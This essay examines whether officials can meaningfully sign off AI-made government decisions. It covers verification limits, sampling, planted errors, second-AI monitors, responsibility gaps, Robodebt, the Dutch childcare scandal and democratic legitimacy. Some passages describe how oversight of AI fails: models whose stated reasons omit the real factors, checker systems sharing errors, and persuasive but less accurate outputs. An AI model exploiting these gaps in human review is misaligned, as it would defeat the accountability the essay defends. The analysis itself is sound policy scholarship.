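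Officials cannot reliably check a decision by reading the system's stated reasons. Relins and Birks point to research showing that a model's explanation often leaves out the factors that produced its answer.

British asylum casework shows the dilemma on a small scale. The Home Office piloted two AI tools in 2024, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. One summarises asylum interviews and the other answers questions about country policy. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, reports that both were in full use by April 2026. Its *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) cites the Home Office's estimate that AI saves 23 minutes per case. A caseworker may use up all of that time rereading the interview transcript, but cannot otherwise tell whether the summary has left out a threat that the applicant mentioned only once.

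Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A mathematician or an AI system may need months to find a proof, but if they write it in a suitable formal language, a small program can check every step, often within minutes. Anyone who trusts the program can accept the proof without understanding it or trusting its author.

Simple programs can check some government work, so people do not have to. An AI system might search millions of possible timetables for a court, and a program can then confirm that the chosen timetable never puts a judge in two rooms at once. Another program can recalculate a pension from the formula in the statute.

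A program can check only what someone has specified. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but that may not be the statement anyone needed. Relins and Birks cite tests in which AI-written code passed its automatic checks but was often still unfit for use. A court timetable can satisfy every rule on the list and still put a witness who uses a wheelchair in an upstairs courtroom, because nobody included a rule about wheelchair access.

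Asylum summaries can be quick to check for invented or distorted statements, but not for omissions. If each sentence of the summary links to a line of the transcript, a caseworker can confirm it in seconds. To rule out omissions, the caseworker has to read the rest of the transcript.

Open-ended policy is harder still to check. If an AI system advises a minister to move £2 billion from hospitals to care at home, officials can check the sums, the sources and whether the law allows the transfer. They cannot run a program to confirm the forecast of how many families will cope, and they may not know for years whether the forecast was right. The minister must also decide whether shorter hospital queues justify a heavier burden on relatives. The minister can make this value judgement without redoing the analysis, as long as the system has described the trade-off honestly.

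Relins and Birks are therefore right about a large part of policy advice, especially forecasts and summaries of evidence. But they treat verification as all or nothing, and a partial check can be worth its cost. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that would waste £1 billion, and an expert reading it for a week would have a 30% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. That week is worth £15 million on average. But an expert who finds nothing should not tell the minister that the plan is sound.

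### Ways to make checking work better

The cheapest remedy is to check a sample. Ten reviewers could examine 840 of the agency's 200,000 daily decisions. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about eight errors a day, and within a month the agency will have a good estimate of the error rate, provided the reviewers recognise the errors. Sampling is particularly good at exposing systematic mistakes, such as a misreading of the rules for carers, because they recur.

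Sampling is bad at finding rare disasters. If one decision in 100,000 is disastrous, the agency makes two of them every day, but the sample will include one only about every 120 working days. The EDPS adds that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, and does nothing for people whose cases fall outside the sample. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is less confident, which helps if the agency knows where the risk lies.

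Officials can also record their own judgement before they see the AI system's answer. This is only a partial remedy, because Kahn and colleagues' participants answered first and some still gave up a correct answer when the AI system disagreed. Recording a judgement first also removes the time saving, because the official has to do the whole job. An agency could do this for the gravest decisions and a sample of the rest, which would also keep officials in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Officials who only approve an AI system's work may likewise lose the skill they need to check it.

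Besides measuring *d*, planted errors can keep officials alert by making errors more common. If one case in 50 is planted, at least 2% of the cases an official sees will contain errors, even if the system itself is wrong only once in 10,000 cases. An agency that reviews everything would need about 50 reviewers on top of the 2,380 to do this.

Testing reviewers once is not enough, because a reviewer who does well in the first week may do badly by the sixth month. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely on systems that gave them direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors.

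Only another AI system could read all 200,000 files closely at a reasonable cost. If it flagged 2% of the decisions as possibly wrong, officials would have 4,000 cases a day to settle, which is work for about 48 people. They would also use their time better, because errors should be much more common among flagged cases. The agency could also test the second system on thousands of planted errors a day, which no human reviewer would tolerate.

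When a second AI system checks the first, the main danger is that both make the same mistakes. If the first system is wrong in 1% of cases and the second catches 90% of its errors, 0.1% of decisions remain wrong. But if half the errors come from something the systems share, such as the same misleading training data, the second system may miss all of those, leaving 0.55% of decisions wrong, more than five times as many. Using systems from different developers should help, but the agency would have to measure how often they still make the same mistakes.

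Officials also need a way to settle disputes between the two systems. They can check a date or a rule, but if a dispute depends on reasoning they cannot follow, they may choose the more persuasive side. Relins and Birks cite experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in which the methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

### What the signatory relies on

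With these remedies in place, the official who signs a decision relies mostly on evidence about the system that made it. The official knows how often the system was wrong in last month's sample, how many planted errors the reviewers caught, and that the second system did not flag this case. Doctors similarly rely on trials, and on the regulator that examined them, when they prescribe a drug whose chemistry they cannot check.

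A system's error rate can be a reasonable basis for approving a decision, depending on who measured it. If the figure comes from the company that sold the system, or from the team that promised the savings, the official signing is trusting people who have an interest in a low error rate.

Relins and Birks doubt that good evidence exists for general-purpose AI at all. They argue that an agency can learn little about one use from results in another, and that a new version of a model may behave differently from the last. That is a strong reason not to rely on another agency's error rate, but a weaker objection when an agency makes the same kind of decision 200,000 times a day, because it can collect its own evidence and do so again after every update.

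A minister deciding on a pension reform that comes up once in 30 years cannot check an AI system's advice by sampling similar decisions, because there is no large set of them to sample. The minister can have officials check the figures, and can ask a separate team, using an AI system from another developer, to work on the problem without seeing the first answer. If the two answers agree, the minister can be somewhat more confident, although both systems may have learned the same mistaken economics. The minister otherwise has to rely on the system's record on other problems, and on someone's opinion of how closely those problems resemble this one.

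## Who is responsible when the signatory could not have known

Even a signatory with good evidence about an AI system will sometimes sign a decision that turns out to be wrong. For example, an official refuses a woman's disability benefit on the recommendation of a system that gets 999 cases in 1,000 right. A second system flagged no problem, and nothing in the file looked odd. But the refusal was a mistake, and the woman loses her home before she wins her appeal. She may get the payments she missed, but she will probably also want to know who was at fault.

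If the signatory could not have known that a decision would cause harm, possibly nobody is responsible for that harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that no person had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame.

### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, in a paper on machines that learn. Robert Sparrow developed the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) and considered whether the machine itself could be responsible. Together they give four premises:

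1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and could have prevented it.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that its makers and users can neither foresee nor control.
3. Some of those actions cause harm.
4. The machine cannot bear the blame itself.

If all four are true, some harms have nobody to blame.

The first premise is common sense, since few people would blame a driver for a brake failure that no mechanic could have detected. The second is more controversial. When an ordinary machine does harm, people usually hold the operator responsible if the machine worked as specified and sometimes the manufacturer if it did not, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains. Matthias thought learning machines broke this arrangement, because the manufacturer no longer writes the rules they follow. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he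 thought society had to either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. He did not consider a ban realistic.

Many of today's AI systems stop learning before an agency starts using them. The argument still applies, because developers cannot predict what these systems will do in every case.

Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people. The commander sent it out, but the more freely it chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it.

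The official who denied the benefit had more control than Sparrow's commander, because declining to sign would have prevented this harm. But the official could not have known to decline, because nothing distinguished the bad recommendation from the 999 good ones. Refusing to sign any of the 1,000 would have done far more damage.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. In the woman's case, there is a *culpability gap* if nobody deserves blame or punishment. There is a *moral accountability gap* if the people involved cannot explain to her, or to themselves, what they did and why. There is a *public accountability gap* if no official or minister can give Parliament a proper account of the decision. An *active responsibility gap* exists before the harm occurs if nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent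 it.

A remedy for one responsibility gap may do nothing for the others. If a minister resigns, the woman still has no explanation. If the agency has kept good records of its tests, it may be able to explain to Parliament what happened, even though nobody was culpable. A signature can make the active responsibility gap worse, because the developer may expect the official to catch errors while the official assumes the developer has already removed them.

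John Danaher added a *retribution gap* in 2016. He argued that people who suffer harm want to see a culprit punished, and will still want this as machines cause more of the harm and fewer people deserve punishment for it. One danger is that people will find a scapegoat. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) also cites his paper for the risk of vigilantism. Danaher also saw an opportunity for those who want the law to rely less on retribution.

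### The person who takes the blame anyway

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Elish described a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation and harms the nearest human.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission called their actions the main factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, although it also criticised their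 training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally did it. Elish argued that public accounts of both accidents concentrated on the errors of the people at the controls and gave too little weight to the systems that had made those errors likely.

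These people did make mistakes, as did Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that a television programme had been streaming on her phone. They also found that Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, and criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

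A signing official is easy to blame because the file shows their name, the time of the approval and perhaps a ticked box confirming that they reviewed the evidence. It is much harder to find out who chose the training data or who decided that each official should get through 84 cases a day.

Matthias feared that nobody would be to blame, and Elish that the wrong person would be. Addressing one worry can make the other worse. A government that names a responsible official for every decision may create thousands of moral crumple zones, but protecting those officials may leave people harmed by the system with nobody to hold responsible. Both problems can also arise in the same case, when nobody deserves the blame for a wrong refusal but the official is blamed anyway.

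### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that people still blame a human for a mistake when a machine has also made one. Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked participants about crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, participants blamed the human more. An official who signs a system's bad recommendation is in much the same position as a driver who fails to correct the car's mistake.

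*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports two experiments about bail decisions, each with 200 participants. People blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same task, and wanted both to justify their decisions. But they assigned humans more responsibility for present and future duties, such as making sure a task goes well. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Noh in which members of the public spread responsibility across networks of people and AI systems. Neither result suggests that the public would always single out the official, but a defendant who blames a program still has nobody to sanction.

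A more recent experiment comes closer to the signatory's position. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. When the radiologist had worked without AI, 56% sided with the patient. That rose to 73% when an AI system had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. When the AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the 56% without AI.

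If officials can expect the same treatment, the safest course is to sign whatever the system recommends. An official who wrongly overrides the system looks reckless, while one who follows a bad recommendation is in no more trouble than they would have been without the system. But agreeing with the system doesn't offer much protection, since half of the jurors still held the radiologist liable for a mistake that the machine had also made.

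These participants read short stories in which the researchers had already decided who made which mistake. In a real scandal, ministers, contractors and officials all have reasons to give different accounts of what happened, and the official at the end of the chain usually has the least help in publicizing theirs.

### Three replies to the argument

Some philosophers doubt that AI has created a new responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible involves several practices, such as asking for their reasons and demanding that they do better, and that these can adapt to new technology. Peter Königs (2022) asked people who fear these gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be so bad.

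Königs's challenge is a good one. In 1980 a caseworker might have refused a benefit because a hospital had sent the wrong patient's notes. If no reasonable check would have revealed the mix-up, nobody in the benefits office was to blame. People called such an error an accident, and the state corrected it and perhaps paid compensation. An AI system's unforeseeable error could be the same kind of accident.

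Even when a signatory could not have foreseen a particular wrong decision, the total number can be foreseeable. If an agency makes 200,000 decisions a day with a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, its head knows to expect about 200 wrong decisions every day. Nobody knows in advance which people will be harmed, but someone decided that 200 wrong decisions a day was acceptable.

In a second reply, *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's commander can deserve blame for what the weapon did, because being able to choose not to activate it was a form of control. Santoro (2026) makes a related argument about public administration in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* By the time an official sees a recommendation, other people have already chosen the system's objectives, its data and the trade-offs between its goals. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy"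 for attaching accountability to the visible result while ignoring those earlier choices. The policy analyst Richard Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, also wants agencies to answer for the AI they use, including AI from outside vendors.

This reply is largely right, but it changes what the blame is for. Suppose human caseworkers used to get one case in 50 wrong, and the agency tested the AI system properly and provided quick appeals. Then using it was a good decision, and the head of the agency does not deserve blame because one of the remaining errors cost a woman her home. The state may still owe her compensation, since liability does not have to depend on fault. If the agency skipped the tests to save money, its head is to blame, and would be even if the system had happened to work.

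Responsibility for deployment can also be split among many people and companies, so that each holds little of it. A minister sets a savings target, a purchasing team chooses the supplier, the supplier adapts another company's model, and a manager switches off a warning that appears too often. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". Naming one person who must approve deployment would help, if that person can delay it.

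There is also some evidence that people are less honest when they delegate to machines. In a 2025 study by Köbis and colleagues, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, but fewer than 20% were honest when they instead told a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy. They did not have to tell the machine to lie, which may have made it easier to let it lie. Holding the person who sets the aim responsible at least removes the excuse that they never asked for a lie.

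A third reply is that someone can close the gap by choosing to take responsibility. Maximilian Kiener (2022) assumed for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, and asked whether a person could take responsibility by saying so, much as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier proposed that a military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Kiener rejected that proposal but thought a person could take on answerability, even after the harm had happened.

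A signature could be a promise to find out what happened if something goes wrong, explain it as far as anyone can, and face the person harmed. The signatory would not have to pretend to have understood the system's reasoning. This would give signatories a real duty even when they could not have known about an error.

But the promise has to be voluntary, and a junior official who will lose their job for not signing has not really volunteered. Governments often assign the responsibility instead. In a speech in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Institute of Public Administration Australia ACT*, an Australian minister told public servants, "You are accountable for AI errors." That is reasonable for someone who used a chatbot to draft a memo and could have checked it, but much less so for someone who has to approve 84 recommendations a day. Lucy Poole (2026), a deputy head of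 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, told a meeting of audit committee chairs that "the accountability still sits with us". Senior people are in a much better position to make that promise, because they can change the system.

### Ministers who did not know

Defenders of the existing arrangements can also point out that ministers have always answered for things they did not know about. Dugdale resigned in 1954 over his officials' mistakes, and no minister has ever been able to observe an official's reasoning directly.

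Antonia Romeo, Britain's Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service, restated the doctrine behind this in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (2026), a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November. She said the *Carltona* principle means that there is "no distinction between the decisions of officials and Ministers", and called it the core principle under which the civil service still operates. The *Adams* case showed that the principle has exceptions. Romeo was arguing for major changes to the civil service while preserving its best traditions.

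If the same principle governed a department that relied heavily on AI, responsibility would run from the system, through the officials in charge of it, to the minister. Nobody could escape it by pointing out that a machine had made the decision. Two recent scandals show how much this kind of responsibility protects people when ministers say they were not told.

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly between the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then had no income and claimed benefits in the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government then required them to prove that they had not, and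 demanded repayment if they could not.

The Robodebt calculation was simple arithmetic that any official could follow, and it was unlawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) put the wrongful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this.

Some officials had known of the problem from the start. Legal advice in 2014 had warned that averaging income might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled another department while preparing the proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an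 independent watchdog, in 2017. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

No minister resigned over Robodebt, and Scott Morrison, the social services minister who took the proposal to Cabinet's spending committee, became prime minister in 2018. A royal commission referred him to the National Anti-Corruption Commission for allowing Cabinet to be misled, but the anti-corruption commission cleared him in March 2026. *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) quotes a passage according to which he was "expected to rely on the advice of his department" and the departments were at fault for his failure to notice that the proposal was misleading.

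The commission was investigating corruption, and an honest minister can still have failed at the job. Pearls and Irritations' *Ministerial responsibilities and Robodebt* accepts that Morrison was entitled to expert advice on whether the scheme needed new legislation, but argues that ministers must also probe their advice and that the commission largely ignored whether averaging was a sound policy. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* is harsher, arguing that a careful minister can escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised".

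Officials could not plead ignorance so easily. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Its head wrote that "Simply saying 'but I wasn't told' does not cut it." The commission named two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, but could not punish them because they had left the service. It recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for four people still in the service, one of whom retired before being penalised.

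The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell and Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and it had too little other evidence. The Greens, an opposition party, complained that the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had "walked away scot-free" (The Point, 2026).

Campbell, whom the anti-corruption commission cleared, said she was being made a "scapegoat", according to Information Age. Bill Shorten, then minister for government services, denied it. She was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because she ran the department and the Public Service Commission found that she had caused averaging to resume in 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate.

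The state paid the compensation with taxpayers' money, even though Beach called the scheme "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility". In June 2026 Beach approved a settlement of A$475 million, on top of about A$112 million that Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says victims received in 2022. SBS put the number of registered claimants at about 125,000. By then all the investigations that followed from the royal commission had ended, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017, told reporters that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". This is Danaher's retribution gap, but in a case where many people were at fault.

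Ministers did lose office over the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. For more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. From 2013, it used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications officials should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that not having Dutch nationality could raise a person's risk score, and that the officials who examined the applications were not told why a score was high.

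Some families came under suspicion because of the model, but the consequences were so severe because officials demanded back a whole year's benefit over small paperwork errors. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, resigned in December 2019. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*. Eric Wiebes, who had earlier held Snel's post, left the government immediately. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. But Mark Rutte, the prime minister, stayed on as caretaker, won the election two months later, led the next government until 2024 and then became secretary general of NATO.

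Dutch prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million that year, but the money stayed within the state. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government, Parliament and the courts had all failed.

Someone in the tax authority had known in this case too. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser who became the junior minister in charge of compensation in late 2024, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it.

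Ministers sometimes answer for what they did not know, but only after a large scandal and several years. Rutte's return to office is not necessarily a failure of accountability, since voters knew about the scandal and could have chosen someone else. In Australia, the minister largely avoided responsibility by claiming not to have known.

More importantly, neither scandal was a true responsibility gap, because investigators could assign fault to individuals who had known about the problem and left memos and emails behind. If an AI system had made an error that no official could have recognised, there would have been no 2014 legal advice for anyone to hide. Fault would be much harder to assign if the minister could honestly say that he had relied on the department, and the department could honestly say that it had relied on the system.

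### Would strict liability help?

One option is strict liability, which would make the signatory liable for any wrong decision, whether or not they could have known about the error. This would give people a reason to take their signatures seriously, but the effect depends on what the signatory can do about the risk.

If an official signs 10,000 AI-made decisions a year, 10 of them are wrong, and the official must pay £5,000 for each wrong one, the expected bill is £50,000. If careful checking would catch only one error in ten, it would reduce the bill to £45,000, whereas refusing to sign anything would reduce it to zero. Someone who signed anyway would mostly be gambling. A sensible official would refuse the job or demand another £50,000 in pay, in which case the government would be paying a lot for a scapegoat.

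Liability works better when it falls on those who can change the system. An agency that makes 50 million decisions a year, gets 0.1% of them wrong and pays £5,000 for each error faces an annual bill of £250 million. Better testing that halved the error rate would save it £125 million. The people harmed would also be much more likely to receive the money, since few officials could pay a large claim. But Robodebt shows the weakness of relying on agency liability alone, because a department that pays with taxpayers' money may have little incentive to avoid the loss.

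Governments have tried strict liability for signatories, though the US version excuses many who could not have known. A federal "certifying officer" who signs off a payment is personally liable to repay the money if the payment was illegal or incorrect. The law allows relief for an officer who relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence. It also lets agencies check only a sample of smaller payments, and officers who follow the sampling procedure in good faith are not liable for payments that nobody examined.

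For about two centuries, French public accountants had to repay certain losses out of their own pockets, although they could take out insurance and the finance minister often waived most of the debt. In 2023 the government replaced this rule with a system that penalises serious faults.

Both countries' experience suggests tying signatories' personal liability to what they can know. An official who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning cannot honestly certify that it was correct to refuse someone a disability benefit. But a senior official can certify that the agency tested the system on recent cases, that its error rate was below a stated limit, and that anyone it refuses can appeal promptly to a person with the power to reverse the decision. It is fair to punish the official who signed if any of those statements is false. If they are all true and the woman still loses her home, the agency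 should compensate her without having to find someone to blame.

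## Whether approving what one cannot understand makes a decision democratically legitimate

Certifying that an agency tested its AI system may be a fair way for an official to take responsibility for decisions nobody can understand, but citizens can also ask that those decisions be democratically legitimate. A decision is legitimate in this sense if citizens have reason to accept it as made in their name. A minister's signature may not give them that reason when the minister does not know why the decision is right.

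The argument that it does not has three premises:

1. A public decision is legitimate only if citizens could assess the reasons for it.
2. When a highly capable AI system makes a decision, neither the citizens nor the signatory can assess its reasons.
3. A signature adds no reasons that citizens could assess.

If all three are true, a decision that nobody understands is illegitimate, and signing it does not help.

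Much of the argument on this question comes from Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that algocracy, a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, threatens legitimacy because legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them. He did not think human review would solve the problem. If nobody can interpret the system, the reviewer has no basis for judging its decisions. If a few specialists can, everyone else has to trust them, and the specialists then hold the power.

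The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argued that those who govern must meet a "publicity requirement", which means that reasonably competent citizens must be able to tell whether the people governing them have the right to govern and are governing in the right way. Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari also made publicity central, and split it into two demands. An official must have a reason that connects the decision to the law and to the facts of the case, and the people affected must have access to that reason. For example, the police may fine a motorist for speeding, but not for driving a kind of sports car whose owners often speed. They worried that machine learning supplies reasons like the second.

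Even if the premises are true, they show only that a signed decision still lacks something it needs. To show that the signature adds no legitimacy, one would also have to claim that legitimacy comes only from reasons people can assess. Danaher did not believe that, since he thought both procedures and results matter, and Lazar wrote that legitimacy comes in degrees. A signature might therefore add some legitimacy to a decision that still has too little.

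### Do citizens need to know the reasons?

Suppose a government closes a village school. Some theorists would call the decision legitimate if it leaves people better off overall. Others would ask whether the person who closed the school got that power from the voters through the proper procedure. A third group would ask whether the government can give the villagers reasons that they could assess and that any reasonable villager could accept.

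Danaher rejected the view that only results make a decision legitimate, because it could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty produced more accurate evidence. On that view, citizens would not need to know the reasons for a decision, a minister's signature would not matter, and an AI system with a better record than ministers would be a more legitimate decision-maker.

David Estlund makes a more general objection to rule by experts. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he granted for the sake of argument that some people know best what a government should do, and would do it, but he denied that this entitles them to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Deriving authority from expertise requires a further principle, such as that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle,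 we would have to settle whether Catholics are right before we could say whether they may rule everyone else.

Estlund thought a claim to rule must be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. He applied this to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Education may well help people govern wisely, but the educated might also share some prejudice that outweighs the benefit. Even if researchers control for race, class and other biases they know about, a reasonable person can still suspect that others remain.

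The same suspicion is reasonable about an AI system that beats ministers on every test. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an experiment that put moral dilemmas to four leading language models. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In two other dilemmas, pushing a man off a bridge and sacrificing a patient to save five others, Claude was very reluctant and the other three models were not. A government that chose its AI adviser for forecasting skill alone could also adopt that system's view of when to sacrifice one person for others, which nobody voted for.

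Mulligan argues that Estlund's standard would rule out democracy too, along with every other plausible form of government. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen contends in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that Estlund's argument does not defeat every case for rule by experts. *Authority and Expertise* makes the more practical point that obeying experts helps citizens only if they can identify the experts reliably, and that in a divided society they either cannot do so or have reason to follow different ones. This objection is weaker against an AI system that forecasts floods, whose record anyone can check, than against one that sets welfare policy, where citizens disagree about what counts as success.

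Estlund objected to treating accuracy as a right to rule. His objection doesn't count against a minister who takes an AI system's advice, because the minister has authority through an election and adopts the advice by signing. But if ministers sign only because they could never defend refusing a more accurate system, the system's accuracy has become its right to rule, and the objection applies.

A human signature matters most under theories that base legitimacy on authorisation. As Engel explains, German constitutional law traces public power back to the people. Parliament must pass a statute before the state can interfere with anyone's freedom or property, and the officials who use public power must owe their posts to a government that Parliament put in office. An AI system holds no such post. If this theory is right, an official's signature gives a decision authority that the system cannot,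 whether or not the official adds a reason for it.

Lazar agreed that authority comes from authorisation, but thought that authorisation requires publicity. He imagined a town that deputises 100 residents as litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. One of them then orders you to pick up litter. Since the constable cannot show that anyone granted the power, Lazar doubted that the order gives you any reason to obey. He also compared authorising a government to consenting to something, which counts for little if you do not know what you have agreed to. Chalmers' *AI Ethics* (2023), the announcement of a seminar by Beckman, similarly holds that some features of machine learning are in tension with theories that base legitimacy on the popular will and with those that base it on public reasons.

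One could reject the publicity requirement outright and argue that a government may be legitimate even if nobody can tell, just as a bank's accounts can be in order even if its customers cannot read them. Lazar answers that equality between citizens and rulers is partly a matter of how people understand the relationship, so people who cannot tell whether their rulers treat them as equals lack that equality. This is persuasive for a whole system of government, but less so for each of an agency's 200,000 decisions a day. Lazar allows governments to explain the system that makes the decisions instead of each decision, especially when each one matters little.

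Beckman and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion. They thought a government could legitimately use an opaque system if it had publicly decided to introduce the system, for stated reasons, and if people could appeal to a body that does not itself rely on automation. The first premise is therefore too strong. Citizens need to be able to assess either the reasons for a decision or the reasons for the arrangement that produced it. How far reasons for the arrangement can replace reasons for the decision depends on what is at stake for the person affected.

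### Not knowing how the system works and not knowing why it is right

Suppose an AI system recommends closing the maternity ward of a small hospital. Nobody can trace how billions of numbers inside the system led to that recommendation, but the system also produces an argument for it. Births at the hospital have fallen from 900 a year to 250, the midwives see too few emergencies to stay in practice, and a larger ward is 25 minutes away by ambulance. Local people can understand this justification without understanding the system's internal workings. They can check the facts, and can argue that 25 minutes is too long in winter.

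Neither Lazar nor Danaher asked citizens to understand the mechanism in detail. Lazar thought a government could explain most of what matters without that detail, including which rules the system applied, what data it learned from, who chose it and whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result. The government could also test whether the system treats like cases alike. The health ministry could run the maternity case again with the hospital moved, on paper, to a constituency held by the governing party. If the recommendation changes, the ministry has found a reason for it that was missing from the argument.

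Such tests are necessary because a system's stated argument can leave out the factors that determined its answer. Lazar therefore held that a justification is not enough. Citizens are entitled to know how their government reached a decision, as well as whether someone can defend it afterwards.

Sometimes people cannot follow the justification either. Danaher's example was an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is room. The workers know that this saves space, but they could not find anything without the algorithm. Danaher feared that the systems used for public decisions would also start out understandable and grow into ones people could not follow. He thought citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors a tax system uses to pick out likely evaders, though not every detail of how it combines them. Telling them only the system's purpose would not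 be enough.

He was right about tax investigations, because the Dutch parents whose nationality raised their risk scores needed to know about that factor to object to it. But his standard seems too strict for a system that decides where ambulances wait between calls. Anyone can measure how long patients in each district wait, and nobody is accused of anything. Knowing the system's purpose and results is probably enough, provided the government publishes the results for poor and remote districts separately.

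The second premise is true of the remaining decisions, which have high stakes, no quick measure of success, and a justification too long or intricate for anyone to assess. These are a minority of government decisions, but they include much of what ministers personally sign.

### What a signature can add

People often give valid approval to things they do not fully understand. A patient's consent adds nothing to the medical case for an operation, but a surgeon who operated without it would be committing an assault. The patient does not need to know how the anaesthetic works, and scientists do not fully know either. Since the UK Supreme Court's ruling in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors in Britain must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A finance minister could ask for the same information about a policy without learning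 how the AI system arrived at it.

This shows that an approval can make a moral difference without adding a reason. But a minister decides for millions of others, while patients decide about their own bodies. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that most people have never consented to the government that rules them. The minister's signature can pass on authority that the public has already given, but it cannot replace the public's consent. It passes on little authority if voters did not know that ministers would rely on a system they could not question.

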